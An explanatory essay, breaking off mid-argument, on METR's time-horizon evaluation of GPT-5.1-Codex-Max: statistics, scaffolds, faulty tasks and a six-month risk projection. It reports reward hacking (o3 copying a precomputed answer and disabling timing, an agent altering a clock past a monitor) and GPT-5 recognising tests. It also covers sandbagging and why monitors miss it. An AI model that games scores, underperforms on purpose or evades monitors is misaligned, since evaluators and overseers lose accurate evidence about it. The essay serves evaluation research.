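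The size of the correction is very uncertain because it depends on extending a trend beyond the data. In the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry suggests a reduction of about 30% for the most capable models but cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% time horizon, so this bias probably had little effect on the figures for GPT-5 and Codex-Max.

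The 80% time horizon is harder to estimate. Barry thinks that correcting for noise would raise it by perhaps 20%, but *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates 80% time horizons at about a tenth of METR's figures. Its statistical model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Any given task might be one of the hard ones, so tasks must be much shorter for an agent to have an 80% chance of success. Because the choice of method changes the estimate this much, METR's interval for an 80% time horizon greatly understates the uncertainty.

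### Carrying the errors through

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026 included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans in its estimates of time horizons and their growth. It accounted for failed human attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody completed.

The confidence intervals widened by only 14%, because errors in separate tasks partly average out across a suite of this size and the intervals were already wide because of the choice of tasks.

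The doubling time, which is how long it takes the best models' time horizon to double, was even more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. One possible cause is that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Most long tasks have only estimated times, and Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham worries a consistent error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa expects little effect on the long-run doubling time because the tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000.

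Individual time horizons are much more vulnerable to a consistent error. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is slightly more than the distance from Codex-Max's estimate to either end of its confidence interval.

The choice of people to time could cause an error of this kind. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would finish METR's tasks faster than the professionals it hired. If METR had timed those engineers instead, all its time horizons would be shorter. This matters for AI research automation because such staff do most of the work that AI might take over.

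Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect, increasing time horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Barry had not been able to include failed attempts, so his conclusion that most reasonable changes reduce recent 50% time horizons left out a change that increases them. For Opus 4.6, ErnestScribbler's increase would roughly cancel the 30% reduction Barry suggested for noise. This comparison is crude, since both corrections concern the same human times and may overlap.

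Codex-Max has no comparable reduction to offset the increase. If the same range applies, counting failed attempts would raise its time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to between about 3.5 and 4 hours. That is still inside METR's interval, but a longer time horizon weakens an argument for low risk.

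## Checking whether the measured horizon is too low

A model's results can understate its ability even when the human times are right. The agent may run out of computing budget, use an unsuitable scaffold or face tasks that nobody could pass. METR may wrongly disqualify good attempts, or the model may hold back on purpose. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked for each of these and concluded that none had lowered the estimate enough to change its judgment.

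For some of these checks, METR recalculated the time horizon on more generous assumptions, which limits how large the error could be. For others it looked for a problem and found none, and that is only as convincing as the search. The recalculated figures for Codex-Max, along with two for an imaginary agent that METR used for comparison, were as follows:

| What METR calculated | 50% time horizon |
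|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes together | about 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Best agent on each task, all tasks | about 10 hours |
| Best agent on each task, faulty tasks removed | 15 hours 35 minutes |

### Token budget

A model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens before finishing fails the task, so a small token budget can make a capable model look weak. METR gave Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget in any of METR's evaluations, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action.

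METR then calculated what the time horizon would have been with smaller token budgets, counting any attempt still unfinished when the budget ran out as a failure. Codex-Max's time horizon rose only modestly with tokens beyond the first 5 million. Since the gains had shrunk long before the limit, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped much, at least with the same scaffold.

METR (2026) later tested a larger token budget with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The model's results had not clearly leveled off by 8 million tokens, so METR quadrupled the budget, but the time horizon barely changed.

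### Other scaffolds

METR chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. For Codex-Max, METR also tried Codex, OpenAI's own programming scaffold, and a simple scaffold with autocompaction, which condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can keep going. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and Codex gave an estimated time horizon of less than an hour. The comparison was rough because METR could not run the other two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

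GPT-5 did surprisingly badly in Codex, the scaffold its developer built. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working, in which people check on the agent and reply, whereas nobody replies during METR's tasks. METR's 2026 tests give this some support, because GPT-5 in Codex often ended an attempt by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there.

METR also used those tests to compare scaffolds more carefully. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions, rates them and carries out the best. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. When Codex or Claude Code did much worse than the other scaffold on a task, METR looked for technical faults. It found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and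 it rescored them. After rescoring, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of bootstrap samples, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's setup is "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex. It attributes much of the improvement in what AI could do in practice to those scaffolds, and argues that METR's chart therefore leaves that improvement out. METR's comparisons show no advantage for Claude Code or Codex on its own tasks, but they provide little evidence about work in which a person guides the agent.

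The scaffold checks don't put a firm limit on the error, because METR tried only a few alternatives. None did better, but an untested scaffold might. METR also thinks that agents in the commercial scaffolds might do moderately better with small changes, such as instructions not to give up early. It tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, a related model that might be much better at using that scaffold. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but this is a guess.

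### Faulty tasks and the suite's ceiling

Agents sometimes fail because a task is flawed. It may require a tool the agent lacks, or its instructions may be ambiguous. METR examined many failed attempts by an earlier Codex-Max checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the measured time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

METR expects that removing other faulty tasks would raise the higher figure somewhat further. But the method favors the model, because METR examined only failures and would not have noticed a fault that made a task too easy to pass.

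Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%. Codex-Max's lead over GPT-5 therefore stayed about the same, but both models came closer to any fixed level of danger.

METR also had to consider whether the task suite was too easy to measure a stronger model. If the only unsolved tasks were broken, a better model could not score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that these failures were genuine.

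When METR evaluated Codex-Max, it calculated the time horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent that does as well on each task as the best real agent did. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours on all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty ones. Codex-Max's was roughly a quarter as long in both cases, so the suite could still measure a better model.

The composite gives only a rough idea of the suite's ceiling. It is too generous because METR picked the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results, and some of those successes may have involved cheating. METR doesn't think anyone could build a real agent that came close to the composite with one attempt per task. But some tasks that no agent had solved may be solvable, which would raise the ceiling.

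METR also gave Codex-Max two programming projects that are scored by hand. METR estimates that each would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game built to a written specification. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, although one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 did.

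If a model could do a project half the time, and its attempts were independent, it would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Codex-Max therefore probably couldn't do either project half the time. This is direct evidence about very long tasks, but it covers only two, and three of the five attempts at each used an earlier checkpoint.

### How METR handled cheating

Some agents pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or taking a forbidden shortcut. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. It found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it as its own and disabled part of the timing. METR counts such attempts as failures. This lowers the time horizon, so METR could underestimate a model if it were too strict.

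To find cheating by Codex-Max, METR used GPT-5 to review 385 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. GPT-5 flagged 27 attempts, and METR's staff read them and confirmed that 14 were cheating. Counting the 14 as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

The 14 attempts were about 4% of the total, but they lowered the estimate by more than a quarter, possibly because they were concentrated in the long tasks, where a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR reported that an early version of o3 had cheated more than 43 times as often on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks as on HCAST tasks.

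This check limits how far the measured horizon could be too low. Even if all 14 attempts had been legitimate, Codex-Max's time horizon would have been only about 3 hours 50 minutes. When METR also removed the seven faulty tasks, the figure rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours to 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this "still seems far from concerning".

That is a fair description of Codex-Max itself, but 5 hours 15 minutes is almost twice the main estimate. A projection from that figure would also be almost twice as high, and METR did not publish one. The upper end of the interval is less informative because it is above even the composite agent's 15 hours 35 minutes, and the suite could hardly confirm or exclude a time horizon that long.

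Cheating that METR missed would make the estimate too high, which doesn't weaken a finding of low risk. METR's monitors do miss some cheating. The monitor it used for Codex-Max had caught 95% of known cheating by other models. METR (2025) also tested monitors on MALT, a collection of 10,919 labeled records of agents' work. The best one caught 87% of cheating at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts.

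Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent had to make a program faster but instead altered the clock, so that the program seemed to run in a thousandth of the actual time. A monitor based on o4-mini gave this attempt the lowest suspicion score. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious cases from GPT-5.

Counting cheating as success worked as a check on Codex-Max because the estimate stayed within the range the suite could measure. In 2026, doing so pushed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol far outside that range.

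### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to account for by recalculating the time horizon. METR can rescore an attempt that it has identified as cheating, but it doesn't know which failures, if any, were deliberate. It therefore looks for signs of sandbagging, mainly in the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning).

A model that knows it is being tested has a chance to sandbag. GPT-5 once correctly identified a METR task by name in its reasoning, and it sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in, according to OpenAI. In other attempts, it misidentified who was testing it. METR expected Codex-Max could recognize METR's tasks fairly easily.

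OpenAI's system card also included a finding from another evaluator, Apollo Research, that GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested when it acted deceptively. This suggested that the model might behave better when it suspected a test. But in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo says it no longer considers the correlation clear evidence of that.

For GPT-5, METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to review 789 attempts and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. For Codex-Max, METR examined the reasoning in just 81:

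- 31 were attempts at RE-Bench tasks, 11 of them by an early checkpoint.
- 20 came from Subversion Strategy Evals, a set of tests about evading human safeguards.
- 30 came from scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. Codex-Max never took the harmful action.

METR's staff read all 30 harmful-action transcripts. A monitor based on GPT-5 reviewed the other 51 and flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but staff judged all seven to be false alarms. They did find some odd language, such as a reference to "code illusions", as they had with GPT-5.

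Only the 31 RE-Bench attempts involved tasks from the time-horizon suite. METR read no reasoning from the far more numerous HCAST tasks, probably because the version of Codex-Max with visible reasoning came without a guarantee that OpenAI would not keep the data. METR requires such a guarantee before running its private tasks.

The monitor is also unproven against real sandbagging. It had caught 79% of the sandbagging examples in MALT, but METR had created those by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then using another model to remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR had found no severe case of a model sandbagging without being told to, so it could not measure how often the monitor would catch one.

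Real sandbagging might also look just like the mistakes of a weaker model. METR concluded that evaluators should probably not rely on reading transcripts to catch it, even when they can see the model's reasoning. Comparing a model's performance across many tasks might reveal more.

METR's better argument against sandbagging is indirect. Codex-Max's time horizon fit the past trend, and other benchmarks and METR's own experience with the model also suggested a mild improvement on GPT-5. OpenAI said the result matched what it expected from the increase in computing power. To hide a large jump in ability, Codex-Max would have had to hold back consistently and by about the amount needed to look like a mild improvement.

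METR also argued that Codex-Max was too unreliable for such sophisticated deception, since its 80% time horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. Codex-Max could have lowered its own scores by sandbagging, so METR based the two-hour limit on earlier models. This avoids circular reasoning but assumes that Codex-Max had not improved far more than expected. The argument is therefore weakest when a model has improved suddenly, which is when METR would most need to detect sandbagging.

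METR called its evidence weak and said it was "not as confident as we'd like to be". It had been similarly cautious about GPT-5. A sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests because METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures, though METR thought this was probably well beyond current models. It suggested giving more dangerous models extra training to draw out their full ability.

### What METR took on OpenAI's word

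METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about Codex-Max on November 5, 2025, and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. It had not independently verified the answers and assumed they were true. METR summarized them as follows:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
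| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The measured abilities fit the trend in computing power, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
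| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and allowed it no security-critical work without some human oversight |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour upper bound were reasonable | It gave METR confidential information about them |

OpenAI had made similar statements about GPT-5, including most of those in the first three rows. But for GPT-5 it said it knew of no techniques or tools that would drastically improve performance, while for Codex-Max it said only that it had shared any such techniques with METR. The Codex-Max report's statement about monitoring also refers to GPT-5's reasoning, perhaps because METR reused the earlier wording.

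Many of METR's findings about Codex-Max don't depend on these statements. METR observed for itself how the model performed with its scaffold, how little it gained from extra tokens and how it failed the two long projects. The recalculations for cheating and faulty tasks also use METR's own data. Together, these findings support the limited conclusion that the version METR tested had a time horizon of a few hours on this suite when it worked the way METR observed.

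METR relies on OpenAI's statements to conclude that the measured horizon was close to the best the model could do. If OpenAI had suppressed some of the model's abilities or kept a much better scaffold to itself, METR's tests could have missed that. METR's conclusion that the model wasn't sandbagging also depends on OpenAI, because a model trained to hide its reasoning might write nothing suspicious. The forecast also depends on the confidential information behind the 20-hour bound.

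OpenAI could also be mistaken about its own training. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. Such scoring can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure.

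*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The incident shows that a developer can put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident, so an honest assurance may still be wrong. It doesn't show that OpenAI's statements about GPT-5 or Codex-Max were false.

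Asking follow-up questions can catch some of these mistakes. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked Anthropic for similar assurances. It then questioned employees in writing and in interviews, which helped Anthropic discover internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

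## Projecting the time horizon six months ahead

METR tested a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its verdict also covered any models OpenAI might build over the next six months. To judge those future models, METR assumed that time horizons would keep growing roughly as they had before.

### A forecast without a date

METR's first forecast of this kind, in the August 2025 report on GPT-5, covered only "incremental development", meaning a step no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, and set no date.

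The step from o3 to GPT-5 was fairly small. The forum commenter tdko noted in *tdko's shortform* that METR estimated a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of about half. Another step of that size would lead to about 3 hours 25 minutes, which would take four months if time horizons double every seven months, or a little over two if they double every four. METR's reassurance might therefore have stopped applying in either October or December 2025, and readers had no way to tell which.

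The definition also made the claim very hard to refute. If OpenAI had built something far better than GPT-5, the improvement would have been too large to count as incremental. METR set its next forecast in calendar time to avoid this circularity.

The measured increase from o3 to GPT-5 also depended on the tasks used. On the enlarged TH1.1 suite, METR later estimated time horizons of 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of 77%.

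### The Codex-Max projection

For Codex-Max, METR used the same hierarchical bootstrap that produces its confidence intervals, but took two numbers from each redrawn set of tasks. One was Codex-Max's time horizon, and the other was the rate at which OpenAI's models had improved over the past few years. It then let the time horizon grow at that rate:

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{(t+60)/D}$$

Here *h*₀ is Codex-Max's time horizon in that draw, *D* is the doubling time in days, and *t* is the number of days since the model's release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results, so only one draw in 40 gave a longer time horizon.

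METR had good reason to take both numbers from the same draw. A draw that happens to include many long tasks that recent models can do raises Codex-Max's time horizon and makes OpenAI's recent progress look faster. Drawing the numbers separately would miss this connection and make the range of outcomes too narrow.

The 60 days allow for unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI might have been using a model as capable as Codex-Max internally before November, so METR counted growth from two months earlier. (Some copies of the report print "604 days" because a footnote number has run into the 60.) The allowance raises every later figure by about 20% at a seven-month doubling time and 40% at a four-month one. METR chose it before OpenAI had shared anything on the subject, and says confidential information later let it settle the matter with more confidence.

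The result was a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR raised this to 20 hours because it believed most other extrapolation methods would give less than that. The extra margin of about 50% is a judgment, based partly on the confidential information, and outsiders can't check it. Some of the margin was necessary because six months from the report's publication runs to mid-May, and another month of growth at a four-month doubling time would bring the worst case to about 16 hours.

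A simpler calculation gives a rough sense of these figures. Mid-April is 147 days after the report came out, and the allowance for unreleased models adds 60 days, for a total of 207 days of growth.

| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes (METR's estimate) | about 5 hours | about 9 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (upper end of the interval) | about 11 hours | about 19 hours |

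All four results are below 20 hours, although the last is only just below. METR's 13 hours 25 minutes is lower than the most extreme combination because a single draw seldom has both a very high starting point and very fast growth.

METR's 20-hour bound leaves less margin if its estimate for Codex-Max was too low. Removing the seven faulty tasks raised that estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and scaling up the worst case in proportion gives about 17 hours. Counting cheating as success as well gave METR's most generous estimate, 5 hours 15 minutes. That would scale the worst case up to about 26 hours, which exceeds the bound, although METR had good grounds for treating the cheating as failure.

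### How fast time horizons have grown

The projection depends on the doubling time, and METR has published several estimates of it. They differ mainly in the years they cover, but also in the tasks they use.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days (METR calls this 7 months) | 162 to 223 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
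| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | not given |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | not given |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its task suite in January 2026. Time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. After a correction in March 2026, the doubling time was about 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

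In the most recent update, published on November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

The choice of starting year changes the doubling time by a factor of two, so it doesn't help much here that, as ErnestScribbler correctly found, changing the human completion times barely affects it.

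When METR wrote the Codex-Max report, it could not tell whether time horizons were doubling every seven months or every four, because the model's time horizon was between the two trends' predictions and inside the 95% interval of both. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. But OpenAI's own models had been improving more slowly. From o3 in April to Codex-Max in November, their time horizon grew from 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, a doubling time of almost nine months. Judged by OpenAI's record that year, METR's worst case was aggressive, as METR said.

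The worst case looks less aggressive next to the 89-day doubling time that METR published two months later. At that rate, METR's central estimate for Codex-Max would grow to about 13.5 hours by mid-April, almost exactly the worst case, and the upper end of the interval would grow to 29 hours. The 89-day rate describes the best models from all companies on a different task suite, so it was not the obvious one to use for OpenAI. But it shows that the 97.5th percentile covered a much narrower range of outcomes than it might seem to.

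METR has evidence for the general shape of the curve. In its 2025 paper, it compared exponential growth with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which keeps speeding up until it becomes infinite at a fixed date. The exponential fit the data for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. METR rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown to show where the leveling off might begin. These comparisons don't rule out exponential growth whose rate changed partway through, as the table suggests it did.

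In response to TH1.1, the post *METR Time Horizons* argued that the recent rate of progress was probably temporary because AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the companies' computing costs. The 3.6-month doubling time suggests that progress had not slowed much by November 2026.

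Speculation in the other direction has been no more accurate. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast AI progress, included a curve that rose faster than an exponential. According to tdko, the curve projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes.

### Comparing the bound with what followed

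METR's bound applied only to OpenAI, and the OpenAI models that METR measured by April 2026 appear to have stayed well below it. METR added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its time horizons page in February. Both had shorter time horizons than Opus 4.6, which in March still had the longest METR had measured, at about 12 hours. METR added GPT-5.4 on April 10. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, puts o3's time horizon, in hours, roughly halfway between those of GPT-2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-2's is practically zero and o3's is about two hours, which would make GPT-5.4's very roughly four hours.

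These figures come from TH1.1, while METR made the projection on TH1. If the change of suite raised Codex-Max's time horizon by 11% to 55%, as it did for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes becomes about 15 to 21 hours on the new suite, and the 20-hour bound becomes 22 to 31 hours. METR's March 2026 correction has the opposite effect, lowering time horizons by up to 20%. OpenAI's measured models pass the test under any of these conversions.

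The test is incomplete, though, because the bound was supposed to cover models that OpenAI was using internally, and METR's page covers only public ones. METR also says it has no time horizon for GPT-5.5. It published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, and under its 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had that model by late April. METR's time horizon figures for the model range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, so they fall on both sides of the bound.

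Other companies progressed faster. Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as Codex-Max, and METR's first estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper end of 20 hours 25 minutes. If METR had projected for the whole industry from this model, the starting point could already have exceeded 20 hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval that extended far beyond 20. These estimates don't contradict METR's verdict, which was explicitly about OpenAI, but they make 20 hours a much less reliable limit on what AI in general would do by spring than it appeared.

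Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly the trend could mislead a well-informed person. On January 14, she predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

By March 5, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought this was much too low. She didn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally, but the model could solve most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that the time horizon would be over 100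 hours by the end of the year. She also doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to measure it.

According to Faisal, the November update found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% time horizon, it is about 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then. The 40-hour figure does fit the new doubling time, since doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's roughly five hours in November 2025 gives about 50 hours a year later. It now looks as if Opus 4.6 was somewhat ahead of the trend, or METR's suite overstated its time horizon, and Cotra may have raised her forecast too much in March.

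### The condition that the trend holds

METR's forecast assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. METR gave no probability for either.

The bootstrap resamples tasks that existing models have already attempted, so every simulated future extends a past rate of growth, and none contains a jump. METR therefore calls its result a "within-model" upper bound, meaning that it holds only if the statistical model is right. The 97.5th percentile of 13 hours 25 minutes does not mean there was a 97.5% chance that OpenAI's models would stay below it.

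METR acknowledged that although the trend covered several years, METR had been making forecasts for only about eight months. It hoped to use developers' plans in future assessments and to set up ways of catching trend breaks early. OpenAI had confirmed that the abilities of Codex-Max, the model METR tested, fit the increase in computing power, but this is only indirect evidence about the model's successors.

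METR would have had difficulty using time horizons to detect a break from the trend early. Suppose OpenAI's next model had a time horizon twice as long as the trend predicted. The confidence intervals extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so METR could easily have mistaken the jump for noise. It would probably have needed a second or third model to be sure, and much of the six months would have passed by then.

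Anthropic may have made such a jump during those six months. Claude Mythos Preview appeared on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on an index of general capability, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. These scores are approximate because the author read them off a graph by eye.

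The stronger evidence appeared a year later. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that the company's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The faster period began about a month before METR published the Codex-Max projection. METR needed high-level access to Anthropic to establish the speedup, and the time horizons of public models had not settled the question.

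The condition is a particular problem for AI research automation. Even a small AI speedup to research, well short of tenfold, should make time horizons grow faster. METR took its growth rates from years when AI probably contributed much less to research, so its forecast left out part of the process it was supposed to assess. The effect might be small over six months, but it could be the largest factor over several years.

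### Whether hours are an even scale

Lewis's more basic objection is that hours don't measure ability in equal steps. An increase of one degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, and a claim about how fast AI is improving needs a scale with the same property. Lewis argues that no current measure of AI has it.

Lewis's example is the step from Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. If equal gains in time were equal gains in ability, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its estimate is very uncertain, but any exponential produces cases like this. The gain from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than Opus 4.1's entire time horizon.

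The share of METR's tasks that models pass has risen much more steadily, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the time horizon. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from people rather than AI, because the time someone needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A student might take weeks to answer an exam question that a doctoral candidate in mathematics answers in an hour, but few would conclude that the candidate is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

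This objection only slightly weakens METR's projection, which predicts future time horizons from earlier ones. The projection depends on the pattern continuing, but doesn't require equal steps in ability. The objection is a bigger problem for the idea of "incremental development", because METR had no way to show that the next 50% increase in the time horizon would be as small a step in ability as the last one.

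Lewis also questions whether progress sped up in 2024. He notes that the trend bends upward at about the point where models finish the very short SWAA tasks and move on to HCAST. An HCAST task is like a chain of small steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of 20 about 12% of the time, and at 95% it completes the chain about 36% of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step therefore produces a large gain on HCAST, so steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration.

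*METR Time Horizons* used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, as a check on METR's result because the index also showed faster progress from 2024. Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared around that time, and they may have bent the index upward in the same way.

A model with a time horizon of a few hours is working through HCAST tasks. If he is right, METR could therefore predict its successors' results on HCAST better with the faster rate. The slower seven-month rate would be misleading because it includes years when models were still working through SWAA tasks.

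In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, however, a small gain in ability adds many minutes to the time horizon. Much of the fast growth since 2024 crossed that range. On TH1.1, GPT-4o, from 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. Growth should therefore have slowed afterward, but apparently it didn't. Going from about five hours to a working week in the year to November 2026 takes three doublings, or one every four months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, which they call entirely empirical because neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate a time horizon.

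Some critics doubt that extrapolated hours describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons that forecasters had derived from Epoch's index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the forecasters' time horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A gap in this direction would make METR's 20 hours a more cautious bound on what models can do at work, but it is also a reason not to take the number literally.

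The meaning of an hour may also change as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can usually divide up a month-long software project. If all long projects were like that, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But it could work for many projects, and then a forecast of 100 hours would greatly understate what such agents could do together.

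## From hours of work to a level of danger

METR judged that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most 20 hours by spring 2026, too low for either AI research automation or rogue replication. It called the figure high but "still below what we consider necessary" for catastrophic risk. The Codex-Max report doesn't give the necessary time horizon. METR couldn't measure where the danger begins, because its suite contains no task in which an agent runs a research program or evades the police. The danger level is an expert judgment, which METR supports with an argument about each precursor and with its experience that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks.

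METR gave examples of projects that would take an expert more than 20 hours and that it expected OpenAI's models to fail more than half the time. These included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails, and writing an efficient program for perfect play in ultimate tic-tac-toe. METR also listed the stargazing program and text adventure that Codex-Max had failed to build. The Flash game and language model projects were entirely hypothetical, and METR had few finished tasks of this length.

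METR also expected the 80% time horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% one, or around five hours. Agents would then still fail more than 20% of day-long tasks, such as repairing a small language model after someone has shuffled the numbers that represent its words.

These examples show that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would be an unreliable software engineer. Whether it could still be dangerous depends on which of the two precursors is considered.

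### Why a tenfold speedup needs almost full automation

METR argues that AI could probably make researchers ten times as fast only if it did nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. Reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas, so researchers who still did all of that couldn't work ten times as fast.

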